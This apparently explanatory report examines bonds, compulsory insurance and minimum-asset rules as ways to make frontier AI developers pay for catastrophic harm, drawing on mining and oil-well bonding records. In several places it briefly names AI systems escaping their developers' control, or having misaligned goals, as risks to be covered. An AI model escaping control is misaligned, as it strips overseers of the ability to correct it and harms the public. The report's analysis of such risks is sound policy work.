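# Safety bonds, mandatory insurance and proof of ability to pay for catastrophic AI risk

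## Why a developer may not pay for a catastrophe it causes

Financial assurance is legally required advance proof that a company can pay for harm or clean-up it may cause. The proof may be cash in a regulator's account, an insurance policy or a bank guarantee. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School finds such requirements in American rules on driving, hazardous waste, construction and banking (Shavell 2005, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*). Several writers now want to extend them to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

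These proposals concern rare and very large losses. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) considers sabotage of power grids and financial networks, new biological weapons, and AI systems that escape their developers' control. For scale, Friedman cites Hurricane Katrina's $125bn of damage and an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16tn. A company that caused a loss of that size would owe far more than it owned, which changes how much it has reason to spend on prevention.

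### Liability and its limit

The law usually holds a company responsible for an injury only after it happens. The victim sues, and the company pays damages if a court finds it liable. Under strict liability, it owes damages for any harm it caused, even if it was careful. Under the negligence rule, it owes them only if it fell short of due care, the level of precaution the court thinks it should have taken. Both rules also discourage accidents, because a company that expects to pay for its accidents has a reason to avoid them.

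That reason matters most when the victims are not the developer's customers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that customers can punish the maker of an unsafe product by buying a different one, while people living near a leaking waste plant can only sue. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, and so has a stake in the subject.) Many of the feared AI catastrophes would harm people who had never bought anything from the developer.

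But a court cannot collect money that the defendant does not have. A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that such a party ignores any harm beyond what it can pay. Someone with $30,000, for example, treats an accident that costs $100,000 exactly like one that costs $30,000. An electric utility with assets of $100m may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100m. It may also spend too little on running the plant safely. Whether to engage in a risky activity and how much care to take are separate decisions, and a remedy that corrects one may not correct the other.

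The formal version is short. Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, *h* the harm and *y* the company's assets. Society does best when *x* minimises

*x + p(x)h*,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability the company minimises

*x + p(x)* min(*y, h*).

If *y* is at least *h*, the two expressions are the same and the company chooses the right level of care. If *y* is smaller, each extra dollar of care saves the company less than it saves everyone else, so the company spends too little on care. It spends less the fewer assets it has, and Shavell shows that below some level of assets it may take no care at all.

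### A worked example

Suppose a developer has $10bn in assets and runs an AI system with a 1% chance each year of causing a $100bn accident. A precaution that costs $300m a year would cut that chance to 0.5%.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $100bn of harm, but can pay at most $10bn. A precaution costing $300m would halve the chance of an accident, cutting expected harm from $1bn a year to $500m. The precaution is worth buying for society because it saves more than it costs. But it cuts the developer's own expected bill only from $100m to $50m, so the developer doesn't buy it. If the accident happens, the victims recover $10bn of their $100bn in losses.

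The developer would buy the precaution only if it had at least $60bn to lose, since half a per cent of $60bn is $300m.

The same problem distorts the decision to run the system at all. Suppose the system earns $400m a year and causes $1bn a year in expected harm. With the precaution, the total cost to society is $800m a year, made up of $300m for the precaution and $500m in remaining expected harm. Both totals exceed $400m, so nobody should run the system. The developer runs it anyway because its own expected bill is only $100m.

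A negligence rule gives developers a somewhat stronger incentive to take care. If courts treat the $300m precaution as due care, a developer that takes it owes nothing after an accident, so it saves its whole expected bill of $100m instead of half. That saving is still less than the precaution costs a $10bn company, but the size at which a company would find the precaution worthwhile falls from $60bn to $30bn. Shavell reaches the same ranking more generally. The drawback is that a developer that has met the standard pays for none of the accidents that still happen, and in this example their expected harm is $500m a year.

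The ranking is not settled. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later article, confirms it for care that takes effort but reverses it for care that costs money. Here the precaution costs money and negligence still ranks higher, at least if the developer knows beforehand what the court will require. So the reversal cannot hold in every case, and choosing a liability rule for AI based on either result would be rash.

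The developer will not insure itself voluntarily either. An insurer with no expenses and no profit would charge $1bn a year to cover the full $100bn, and $900m of that premium would pay for losses that otherwise fall on the victims. This is why proposals for AI insurance usually involve a mandate. If cover is compulsory and the insurer can check whether the precaution is in place, taking the precaution cuts the premium by $500m, so the $300m it costs becomes a good investment. If the insurer cannot check, compulsory cover makes things worse, because the developer no longer has even its own $10bn at risk. The value of a mandate therefore depends heavily on how well insurers can observe and influence the developer's care.

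The simple model has a real weakness because it ignores what owners could lose beyond the company's present assets. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners also lose future profits if the company goes bankrupt. If those profits were worth more than $50bn to the owners of the $10bn developer, they would have over $60bn at stake and would buy the precaution. But the prospect of losing future profits can also discourage precaution. A company that is quickly spending its investors' money may fear falling behind its rivals more than a rare accident, and every dollar it spends on safety brings that more likely failure closer. Trout thinks many AI startups are in this position.

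Whether an AI developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the loss, and there is some disagreement about the question, much of it because writers consider different losses. Friedman thinks it unlikely that any single AI company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale of Katrina or Covid. Trout finds that the largest technology companies could pay a $20bn bill, while many startups could not.

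### Overconfidence and the hope of rescue

A developer that could pay in full may neglect the same precaution for other reasons. Suppose the developer in the example has $200bn, so the whole $100bn loss would fall on it, but its managers believe an accident is ten times less likely than it is. They put the yearly probability at 0.1%, falling to 0.05% with the precaution. They therefore expect the precaution to save $50m, the same amount it saved the poor company, and turn it down.

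A race to build the most powerful system tends to select such managers. In an auction the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the prize was worth, which economists call the winner's curse. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that the most successful AI developers are likewise probably those that most underestimate the risks. Experience corrects this kind of error when accidents are frequent. It cannot do so when the first one is the catastrophe. (Racing weakens care even among people who judge the risk correctly, because, as Friedman notes, a company that moves money and computing power into safety gives ground to rivals that do not.)

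Requiring a developer to set aside more money does not correct its overconfidence, because a company sure that its system is safe would willingly post a large bond and expect to get it back. An outsider who estimates the risk independently and charges the company for it might help, and this is a large part of Trout's case for compulsory insurance. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to work from either, but they tend to charge more for uncertain risks, which optimistic founders tend to ignore.

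Now suppose the managers of the $200bn company estimate the risk correctly but expect the government to absorb nine-tenths of the loss. The accident would then cost the company $10bn, and the precaution would again save it $50m. Trout calls this effect of an expected bailout "charity hazard". Besides writing a cheque to a bankrupt company, the government can move costs from the developer to the taxpayer through emergency services, relief for victims, cheap loans and generous contracts.

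Trout thinks the expectation of a government rescue becomes a greater hazard as governments come to treat AI as critical to national security and the economy. But it is uncertain how far developers can rely on a rescue. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the American nuclear industry faced a backlash from the public and regulators, and a developer that expects similar treatment has less reason to count on being rescued. Where developers do expect a rescue, the direct remedy is for the state to charge them in advance for this implicit protection, at a price that reflects the risk, though governments have found such prices hard to set.

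### The instruments

The forms of financial assurance differ mainly in whose money backs the promise to pay. A surety is a company that guarantees another party's obligation for a fee and can recover from that party whatever it pays out. A captive is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures.

| Instrument | Who holds the money beforehand | Who bears the loss | When payment falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
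| Cash bond | The regulator or a trustee | The developer, up to the amount of the bond | Before the activity starts; the developer forfeits the money if it breaks the conditions |
| Surety bond | The surety | The developer, which must repay the surety; the surety, if the developer cannot | When the developer fails to meet its obligation |
| Letter of credit | A bank | The developer, which must repay the bank; the bank, if the developer cannot | When the regulator presents a demand that meets the letter's terms |
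| Liability insurance | The insurer | The insurer, up to the policy limit (the most it will pay) | Premiums in advance; claims after a judgment or settlement |
| Self-insurance or captive | The developer, or the insurer it owns | The developer | After a claim, from the developer's own reserves |
| Industry pool | The pool, or each member until the pool calls on it | All the members | In advance, or after one member's accident (a retrospective premium) |
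| Government indemnity | Usually nobody; the state makes a promise | Taxpayers, less any fee the state charges | After an accident, often only above a layer of private cover |

The $10bn developer cannot lodge a $100bn cash bond. A surety or a bank could make more money available to victims, but either would expect the developer to repay it and would hesitate to guarantee ten times what the developer owns. Self-insurance adds nothing to the $10bn, although a rule on reserves can stop the owners from withdrawing the money before an accident. A pool adds other developers' assets. A state indemnity may compensate every victim without giving the developer any more reason to take care, unless the state's fee varies with the risk.

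A legislature could instead bar any company with too little capital of its own, an approach Shavell compares with compulsory insurance. A person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1m of harm faces an expected liability of only $1,000. If the law makes this person buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which is much closer to the expected harm of $10,000. A minimum-asset rule excludes the person, even if the activity is worth far more than $10,000. Shavell therefore finds that the best asset requirement is always lower than the harm. For AI, a rule that demanded $100bn in assets would exclude nearly every developer, including those whose systems were worth many times the expected harm. Asset rules can still work better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe how careful a company is, because the company's own money remains at risk.

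Insurance and pools pay only what the developer legally owes. If courts rarely hold developers liable, or if victims cannot prove which system caused the harm, a large policy may never pay out, and its premium will be correspondingly small. A bond can avoid part of this problem because the regulator can set forfeiture conditions that don't depend on a lawsuit.

### How approval differs

In an approval regime, a developer may not proceed until an official decides that its system is safe enough, as with new medicines. Under financial assurance, the official checks only that the money or insurance cover exists. Whoever would lose the money judges the danger, which may be an insurer, a surety or the developer itself.

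Shavell grants that direct safety regulation immediately corrects the lack of care, provided that the regulator knows what to require. In the example, an official who knew about the $300m precaution could order it. But the developer would then face costs of $350m (the precaution plus its remaining $50m expected bill) against earnings of $400m, so it would keep running a system that costs society $800m. If the developer had to insure fully and the insurer could observe its care, the premium would add the missing $450m to its costs, and it would shut the system down. An official with the power to refuse permission could also stop the system, but would need a good estimate of both its harm and its benefits.

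Officials may not know enough to regulate how much care a company takes. In Shavell's later model, the state can see a company's assets but not its level of care, so it can regulate only the assets. Friedman thinks AI regulators are in a similar position, because developers know more and move faster, and a rule that requires audits only above a certain model size becomes outdated once smaller models turn dangerous.

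Financial assurance has the opposite weakness. If a developer can prove its ability to pay, nobody has the authority to stop it from releasing a system that most experts consider reckless. Compulsory insurance partly addresses this weakness, because a developer that no insurer will cover cannot lawfully proceed. Insurers can then stop a developer much as an official could, but they have reason to care only about losses their policies would pay. Trout does not offer insurance as a full substitute for regulation, and Shavell, who finds every remedy imperfect, suggests combining them. A refundable bond puts more of the burden on the developer, which gets its money back only if it meets the bond's conditions.

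## How a posted bond makes the developer prove safety

An assurance bond works like the deposit on a glass bottle, which the buyer gets back on returning the bottle. In the early 1970s, the economists Edwin Mills and Robert Solow separately proposed a similar charge on materials that could pollute. Solow proposed setting the charge at the social cost of the material returning to the environment "in the most harmful way possible" and giving money back to users who disposed of it more safely. With such a deposit, the regulator doesn't have to catch polluters in the act. Economists knew the idea well by 1985, when Peter Bohm and Clifford Russell compared the instruments of environmental policy in a handbook chapter.

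In *Environmental bonds and environmental research in innovative activities*, Perrings (1989) extended the bottle deposit, which covers a known harm, to activities so new that nobody can list what might go wrong. He worried about a repeat of thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects. A company launching something new has little reason to look for such hidden harms, because the research costs money and other people would suffer the harm.

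### Setting, holding and releasing the deposit

Perrings has the regulator divide the activity into familiar parts and new ones. For the familiar parts, the regulator calculates an expected loss from past records. The new parts have no records, so the regulator looks for the "focus loss", the worst loss that would not greatly surprise an informed person. Perrings takes this idea from the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who measured uncertainty by potential surprise instead of probability. In Perrings's view, the Chernobyl accident may not have changed the probability of a meltdown at similar plants, but afterwards people would find one much less surprising.

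In the simplest version, the bond equals the expected loss from the familiar parts plus the focus loss from the new parts. If these are $200m and $4.8bn, the bond is $5bn. The focus loss counts in full, however unlikely it is, whereas an insurer that gave it a 1% chance would count only $48m.

This rule is hard to apply to AI because people disagree so much about which outcomes are credible. Trout notes that some experts believe advanced AI might lead to human extinction, and a regulator who found that outcome credible could not name a meaningful sum. The regulator would have to base the bond on a smaller catastrophe and hope that precautions against it also guard against extinction. Trout expects they would, to the extent that the two risks are correlated.

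*A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) describes a bond that the firm pays into an interest-bearing escrow account, on top of any charges for damage already known. The firm gets the bond back, with part of the interest, only if it proves that the suspected damage has not occurred or will not occur. If the damage does occur, the money pays for repairs and compensates the people harmed. In Perrings's model, the regulator revises the size of the bond each period as research results come in, so a firm that shows the worst case to be smaller than feared has less money tied up.

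The firm loses something even if it eventually recovers every dollar, because it could have used the money elsewhere:

*yearly cost = bond × (cost of capital − interest earned)*.

If a developer's investors require a 10% return and the escrow account pays 4%, a $5bn bond costs $300m a year. That is also what the developer gains by earning its release a year earlier. (Perrings's 1989 version is harsher. The interest goes to public research into the danger, so the same bond would cost $500m a year.)

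The yearly cost of the bond gives the firm a reason to do its own research. Perrings shows that the firm will spend on research until an extra dollar of it saves only a dollar in bond costs. If the bond's net cost is 6% a year, a $60m study that reduces the bond by $1bn pays for itself within a year.

The cost of the bond also affects when the developer launches. Suppose a system would earn $240m a year beyond the ordinary return on the money invested in it, enough for its developer to afford a bond of up to $4bn. If the regulator asks for $5bn, the developer either gives up or keeps researching until the regulator lowers the bond to $4bn. The regulator can therefore delay the launch without refusing permission. Perrings compares the firm to a job seeker who turns down offers until one pays enough.

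A bond is most useful when officials know little about either the risks or the benefits of a technology. Kysar (2010), in *Ecologic*, recommends assurance bonds for nanotechnology because both were very uncertain. With a bond, officials still have to estimate the harm, but the firm decides whether the expected profit justifies the cost. Profit can be a poor guide to public benefit, so a bond may stop a project that would have helped many people but earned its developer little.

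A bond of this kind gives the developer little reason to take a precaution that only makes an accident less likely. The $300m precaution in the earlier example would halve the premium for full insurance, but it would not reduce a bond tied strictly to the worst credible loss. The developer would gain only if its evidence persuaded the regulator that the accident was no longer credible. A deposit also doesn't increase what the $10bn developer could lose in an accident if the money comes out of that same $10bn. Most of the pressure on the developer comes from the cost of waiting for the bond to be released.

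### What each instrument makes a developer prove

Someone who sues a developer must show that its system caused the injury and, under a negligence rule, that the developer was careless. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer keeps its money. Much of the evidence is in the developer's own files. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) finds that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures and tests for outsiders to verify safety claims or establish liability after harm.

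The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. It would deal with part of this problem by making frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute argues in its summary of the bill that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when developers hold the records. Even under strict liability, someone must still show that a particular system caused the harm.

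With a refundable bond, the money stays in escrow when the evidence is inconclusive. A developer can no longer benefit from doubt by withholding its test results, and each year it withholds them costs it another $300m. This is what Costanza and Perrings mean when they say that the bond shifts the burden of proof from the public to the firm.

A bond shifts only part of the burden of proof to the developer. Before the firm posts a bond, someone must estimate the worst credible loss, and a regulator that has to justify its estimate still carries much of the old burden. A legislature could avoid this by setting a high bond for every system above some level of capability and letting developers argue for a lower one. After an accident, the money stays in escrow if the firm cannot prove its innocence, but that does not by itself entitle a victim to any of it. Unless the law presumes that the system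 caused the harm, the victim may still have to prove that it did.

An insured developer has an easier case to make. The underwriter, who decides for the insurer whether to offer cover and at what price, estimates the claims the insurer is likely to pay, usually over the coming year. That estimate leaves out harm beyond the policy limit and harm the policy excludes. Trout expects insurers to model how accidents could happen, monitor developers and advise them on preventing losses, so an underwriter may learn a great deal about a system. But the developer doesn't have to prove that the system is safe. If its evidence is weak, it can pay a higher premium or look for a less demanding insurer.

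A surety has a narrower interest still: it mainly wants to know whether the developer could repay it.

| Arrangement | What the developer must show | Who judges it | What happens if nobody can tell whether the system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Nothing in advance | A court, after harm | The developer proceeds |
| Self-insurance | That it has enough money | The regulator | The developer proceeds |
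| Liability insurance | Enough about the risk for an insurer to quote a price | The insurer | The developer pays more, or finds no cover |
| Surety bond | That it could repay the surety; later, that it has met the conditions for release | The surety, then the regulator | The developer proceeds and keeps paying the surety's fee |
| Refundable cash bond | That the feared harm has not occurred and will not | The regulator or an appointed panel | The developer proceeds, but its money stays in escrow |
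| Approval | That the system is safe enough | The regulator | The developer may not proceed |

A bond also makes delay expensive for the developer, at about $800,000 a day for a $5bn bond. A slow or understaffed evaluator would instead help the developer under a proposed American framework that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examines. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate frontier models before release, but it could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline.

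### Objections to bonds

That cost gives the regulator a great deal of power over the firm. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) looks for the weaknesses of bonds by drawing on employment research, where economists had studied having workers post a bond that they lose if they shirk. The paper identifies moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions as the main limits.

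The most obvious problem is liquidity. Many firms cannot set aside enough money to cover the worst credible loss, just as many workers could not afford to buy their way into a job. A bond for the full $100bn accident would cost $6bn a year, even for a developer rich enough to post it. The $10bn developer could only post a bond that covered a fraction of the harm.

A surety could instead guarantee the sum for a fee. If the fee were 1% a year, a $5bn bond would cost the developer $50m a year. Earning release a year earlier would then save it only $50m instead of $300m, so it would have less reason to do the research. The surety market may also be too small for a $5bn bond. According to the National Academies, executives around 2010 thought a $1bn bond for a construction project was probably obtainable with the right partners, and one surety had reportedly capped its bonds at $250m a few years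 earlier.

Shogren and colleagues also consider substitutes for a bond, including wages that rise with a worker's years of service. The worker accepts lower pay at first and loses the higher pay later if the employer dismisses him. A developer could similarly build up its deposit from the system's revenue. This would ease the strain on new companies, but the deposit would be smallest when the system was newest and people understood it least.

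Moral hazard affects the regulator as well as the developer. An employer who holds a worker's deposit can profit by accusing the worker of shirking, and a regulator that holds $5bn may be tempted to find a reason to keep it. An independent trustee could hold the money instead, with any forfeited sum reserved for victims and repairs, so that the regulator's budget never gains. Officials would still have a political motive to delay releasing a bond, because they will be blamed if a disaster follows soon after its release, while few people will notice if they hold it too long.

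Perrings would use the interest on the bond to fund public research. At 4%, a $5bn bond would provide $200m a year, which the researchers would lose once they reported that the danger had passed. That gives them a reason to keep reporting danger, so a fixed research budget would be safer. Perrings expects the firm's own research to have the opposite bias and play down the harm. A regulator that relied on it alone might release the money because the firm had never run an experiment that could have revealed the danger.

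A company facing a $5bn forfeiture will go to court. Clear conditions for returning the bond, written before the company posts it, would narrow the dispute, and a deadline for each decision would stop the regulator from keeping the money by never deciding. But nobody can write complete conditions for dangers that nobody yet understands, and those dangers are the main reason to want this kind of bond.

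Governments have still used bonds where the task is easier to define. Ferreira, Suslick and colleagues (2004) report that several governments were adopting them for oil production. James Boyd, reviewing American rules on financial assurance, concludes that the rules need improvement but have significantly helped with cost recovery, deterrence and enforcement. This is encouraging for bonds on mines and wells, where an inspector can usually see whether the firm has done the clean-up, but it is much weaker evidence for a bond whose release depends on a prediction.

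### An illustrative bond for a frontier model

Nobody appears to have published a detailed design for a refundable AI safety bond. The proposals with the most similar names are for catastrophe bonds, such as those in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*. With these bonds, outside investors lose their money after a disaster, and the developer has no deposit to recover. The design below only illustrates how the steps in Costanza and Perrings might apply to a frontier model, and its sums are invented.

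Before releasing a new model, the developer deposits $5bn with a trustee: $3bn to cover the risk that the model helps someone make a biological weapon, and $2bn to cover the risk that the developer loses control of it. Keeping the sums separate lets the developer recover one without settling every question about the other. A deposit due only at release would not cover accidents during earlier training and internal use, so a legislature might require some of the money sooner.

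The conditions for forfeiting a bond could use definitions from the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the American Congress, although the bill uses them for reporting and audits. The bill was introduced in July 2026 and is pending in committee (LegiScan, 2026). According to PolicyRisk, it treats a foreseeable risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could cause more than 50 deaths or $1bn of property damage in one incident. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" also includes loss of control and the theft of model weights, the numerical parameters needed to run the model.

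Taking a developer's deposit after its AI caused 50 deaths would be easy to justify but too late to prevent them. The developer could instead forfeit the deposit when it lost control of an AI, perhaps before anyone was hurt, but if it expected to lose $2bn by reporting the event, it would have a strong reason to hide it. To encourage reporting, the developer could lose a small part of the deposit if it reported the event promptly and all of it if it concealed the event.

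To get the bond released, the developer could submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use them to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. For the biological part of the bond, the argument might rest on tests in which specialists tried to get dangerous help from the model, including after retraining it to remove its safeguards.

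A few years without an accident should count as only weak evidence of safety. If the true risk of an accident is 1% a year, a developer still has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one.

Probably no one can yet make an adequate safety case for the most capable systems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Anthropic acknowledged the necessary assurance processes did not yet exist for AI able to automate advanced AI research. The company had promised an "affirmative case" identifying the risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them, but the review found the commitment vague. The bond encourages research only if the developer has a realistic chance of meeting the test. If no evidence could satisfy the regulator, the developer would pay $300m a year permanently and gain nothing by investigating further.

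Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to retain a licensed independent organisation to assess them continuously. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that this duty would cover roughly five companies. Such an organisation could also judge the evidence in applications for release. But if the developer chose and paid it, the organisation would know that a favourable report was worth hundreds of millions of dollars to its client. The regulator should therefore assign the assessor and set its fee. With so few companies, government staff might do the work themselves, which the Institute for Security and Technology thinks could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

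Some harm may appear only after the developer has recovered its deposit. Someone might use a model this year to design a pathogen and release it six years later. Holding the full $5bn for ten years would cost $3bn, while holding back only $1bn would cost $600m but leave much less for the victims. Perrings's model allows for this choice because it sets a separate bond for the effects expected at each future date. A developer that had recovered its money would still be liable in court, but by then it might be bankrupt.

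**Published weights.** Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter them, and the developer cannot withdraw the model or see how people use it. To recover its deposit, the developer would have to show that no modified version was likely to cause the feared harm. It would also become harder to prove which copy caused an accident. A regulator might reasonably keep the bond for as long as the model remained dangerous. That danger could end once better defences or newer models made the model's help worth little to an attacker. Until then, a university or small company that gave its model away would owe $300m a year with no sales to pay for it, so for most such publishers the bond would amount to a ban. If someone stole weights that a developer meant to keep private, the developer would be in much the same position, and the regulator would have to reconsider any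 earlier decision to reduce its bond.

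## What bonds for mines and oil wells have achieved

American regulators have held bonds against mines and oil wells for decades, so there is a record of what happens when a bonded company fails. Congress wanted bonds for coal mines because, before the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, companies often dug up the coal and left the land unrepaired. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) that by 2017 a federal programme had spent $3.9bn repairing land abandoned before the act, and that at least $10.2bn of work remained.

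### A coal bond from permit to release

A company needs a permit, usually from a state agency, before it can mine coal. In its application, the company must state how much land the mine will disturb, and how and when it will restore that land. The standards for this restoration, called reclamation, can be specific. On land that is to become forest, West Virginia requires at least 500 woody plants an acre, from at least five species of tree.

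The regulator then sets the size of the bond by estimating what it would cost to carry out the plan if the company did not. The company can deposit cash or other collateral, or pay a surety to guarantee the money. Some states also let it "self-bond", or promise to pay from its own funds. In 2017 regulators held about $7.8bn in surety bonds, $1.2bn in collateral and $1.2bn in self-bonds.

Regulators revise a bond's amount as the mine changes. Wyoming cut one mine's bond by almost $35m in 2017, partly because fuel had become cheaper. Raising a bond can be harder. When Utah reviewed a $445,000 bond in 2014, it asked for another $195,000, but the company had already stopped mining and filed for bankruptcy, and never paid.

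Under the act, the regulator returns the money in stages. A company with a $10m bond can recover $6m once it has filled the pit, regraded the land and controlled the drainage, and more once new plants are established. The regulator keeps the rest until the plants have lasted five years, or ten in dry areas. This gives the company a reason to do the expensive earthmoving promptly.

If the company doesn't finish, the regulator takes the bond and pays for the work. Coal companies forfeited more than 450 bonds between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the clean-up in 52% of cases and fell short in 22%, and in the other 26% regulators did not yet know. Where the answer was known, then, the bond was large enough about seven times in ten. (These percentages count bonds instead of dollars, so they don't show how large the shortfalls were.)

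A bond that is too small leaves the public to pay the shortfall and gives the company a reason to forfeit the bond rather than reclaim the land. If reclamation costs $15m and the bond is $10m, a failing company saves $5m by forfeiting. Some bonds fell short because companies dug outside the approved plan or caused water pollution that nobody had planned for. Others fell short because regulators underestimated the cost of reclamation. Kentucky's method for calculating bonds left out the cost of moving equipment to the site, and the state raised its minimum bonds only after the federal government began the process of revoking the state's authority over them.

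### When a company guarantees itself

Self-bonding is cheap for a coal company because the company sets no money aside and pays no surety. To qualify, it needs a record of solvency and must pass one of several tests, such as having a net worth of at least $10m. Its self-bonds may not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth in the United States. Federal officials approved these rules in 1983, reasoning that some companies were sound enough that bankruptcy was unlikely.

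In 2015 and 2016, three of the largest coal companies in the United States filed for bankruptcy with about $2bn in self-bonds between them. Wyoming had ordered one of them to replace a $411m self-bond in 2015, but the company went bankrupt without doing so. The state could have tried to stop the mining, but a closed mine brings in no money to pay for its clean-up. Wyoming instead let the company keep mining without a valid bond, in return for a priority claim worth $61m, about 15% of the self-bond, if the company was liquidated.

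The company replaced the self-bond about 17 months after the order. All three companies survived their reorganisations, and by late 2017 they had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to. A spokesman for the National Mining Association told Courthouse News that GAO had not cited a single self-bonded company that failed to reclaim its land. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the public lost $2bn, but the outcome depended on the companies surviving, and a bond is supposed to protect the public even if the company fails.

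Regulators also had trouble seeing the danger in advance, partly because a company's accounts describe its past. A healthy subsidiary can qualify for a self-bond while its parent is in financial trouble, and the parent may later draw on the subsidiary's assets. A state may not know how much a company has self-bonded elsewhere, so it cannot easily enforce the rule that limits self-bonds to a quarter of the company's net worth.

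GAO recommended that Congress end self-bonding for coal. The Interior Department had advised states in August 2016 to accept no new self-bonds, but withdrew the advice the following year. Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine ‘self-bonds’* reports that a group representing western landowners also argued that the companies still using self-bonds had good credit and could afford sureties. If so, a ban would cost sound companies fairly little and would stop weak ones from offering promises they may be unable to keep. An AI developer allowed to satisfy a financial assurance rule by showing a strong balance sheet would likewise be offering a promise it might be unable to keep.

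### Shared pools and sureties

Some states let coal companies post bonds for less than the full cost of reclamation if they also pay into a bond pool. A company typically posts a fixed sum for each acre and pays a fee on each ton of coal. If it abandons a mine and its own bond is too small, the pool pays the difference. GAO found such systems in six states, including Kentucky and West Virginia.

A pool lets companies mine when they could not afford a full bond, but it also weakens their reason to reclaim their land, because other companies pay part of the cost if they fail. Federal rules require a pool to give each company a "substantial economic incentive" to do so, but don't define the phrase. A pool funded by a fee on each ton also collects less money when demand for coal collapses, which is when more companies fail.

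Surety bonds make up 76% of coal assurances, so most of the system depends on the sureties staying solvent. The failures that states reported to GAO were small. Alabama had collected $127,000 of $760,000 after one surety failed, and Alaska had collected nothing on a $150,000 bond. In earlier work on environmental clean-up, GAO rated the risk from surety bonds as low to moderate.

IEEFA, a research institute that studies energy finance, warned that sureties might not have the financial strength to meet their obligations. The main worry is a deep slump, when a surety could recover little from the bankrupt companies it had guaranteed. If a few sureties guarantee most of a state's mines, the failure of one could leave many mines without cover at once.

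### What happened when Texas required cover

The coal record shows whether the money was there when regulators needed it, but it is much weaker evidence of whether bonds make companies more careful, since nearly every coal company had to post one. A 2001 change in Texas law offers better evidence. It required oil and gas producers to buy private cover for damage beyond their own assets. According to the American Economic Association, the price depended on a producer's ability to pay for environmental damage and its history of safe operation.

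*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses Texas administrative records to compare how small and large producers responded to the new law. If small producers had been taking risks because bankruptcy protected them, the law should have changed their behaviour most. Large producers should have changed less because they already had more of their own money at stake. They are a useful comparison because they worked in the same state and sold into the same market.

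Small producers' environmental results improved substantially, and their production fell. As some of them left the business, most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower thinks that production may have cost society more than it was worth.

This is close to what Shavell's theory predicts about how much care companies take and how much risky activity they undertake. A poor safety record raised the price of cover, which suggests that the companies providing it considered more than whether the producer could repay them.

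The comparison would be misleading if something else had hurt small producers more than large ones at the same time. The tests in Boomhower's online appendix of the results on company exits, survival and entry make this less likely but do not rule it out. The study also shows that the requirement improved how companies behaved, but not that the Texas bonds were large enough.

The size of an oil company's bond in Texas depends on how many wells it has. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* describes a wave of abandoned wells after 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in the state in a single year, around the time of the pandemic. The director of a group that monitors the state's oil regulator expected taxpayers to pay for plugging many of the wells.

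A fixed bond can fall far behind the cost it is meant to cover, as happened in New Mexico. Until September 2026, a company drilling on state trust land could post between $10,000 and $25,000 even if it had hundreds of wells, although plugging one abandoned well usually costs at least $100,000. KANW's *New Mexico State Land Office finalizes increased bonding requirements* (2026) reports that the state has raised the minimum to $150,000, its first increase in 40 years, and requires more from companies with a record of violations. Even the new minimum may be too low, since a legislative committee estimated that plugging 1,400 wells would cost the state between $700m and $1.6bn, or at least $500,000 a well. Industry groups say the Land Office lacks the authority to make the new rule, and the office has gone to court to confirm its authority.

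### Offshore platforms and the 2024 rule

Companies that drill in federal waters must eventually plug their wells and remove their platforms, a process called decommissioning. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), then the Interior Department agency in charge of offshore leases, estimated the total cost at $35bn to $41bn in *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026). In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that bonds and other financial assurances covered less than 8% of an estimated $38.2bn in decommissioning costs, mainly because the government often waived the requirement to provide them.

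Large companies often sell ageing offshore platforms to smaller, less experienced companies. More than 30 companies with offshore leases have gone bankrupt since 2009. Former owners remain liable for clean-up duties that arose before they sold, so the government can often make a richer former owner pay, but some platforms have no former owner to pursue.

A rule that BOEM issued in April 2024 would have required about $6.9bn in new assurance. In March 2026 the agency proposed to remove most of it.

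| | 2024 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Credit rating that exempts a company | BBB− or better | BB− or better, which is below investment grade |
| Whether a former owner's credit counts | No | Yes |
| Size of the assurance | Enough to cover the clean-up with 70% probability | Enough to cover it with 50% probability |
| Appealing against a demand | The company must post a bond to suspend the demand | The company needs no such bond |
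| Estimated effect | $6.9bn in new assurance | About $6.2bn less than under the 2024 rule |

Under both versions, a company is also exempt if its proven oil and gas reserves are worth at least three times the cost of decommissioning.

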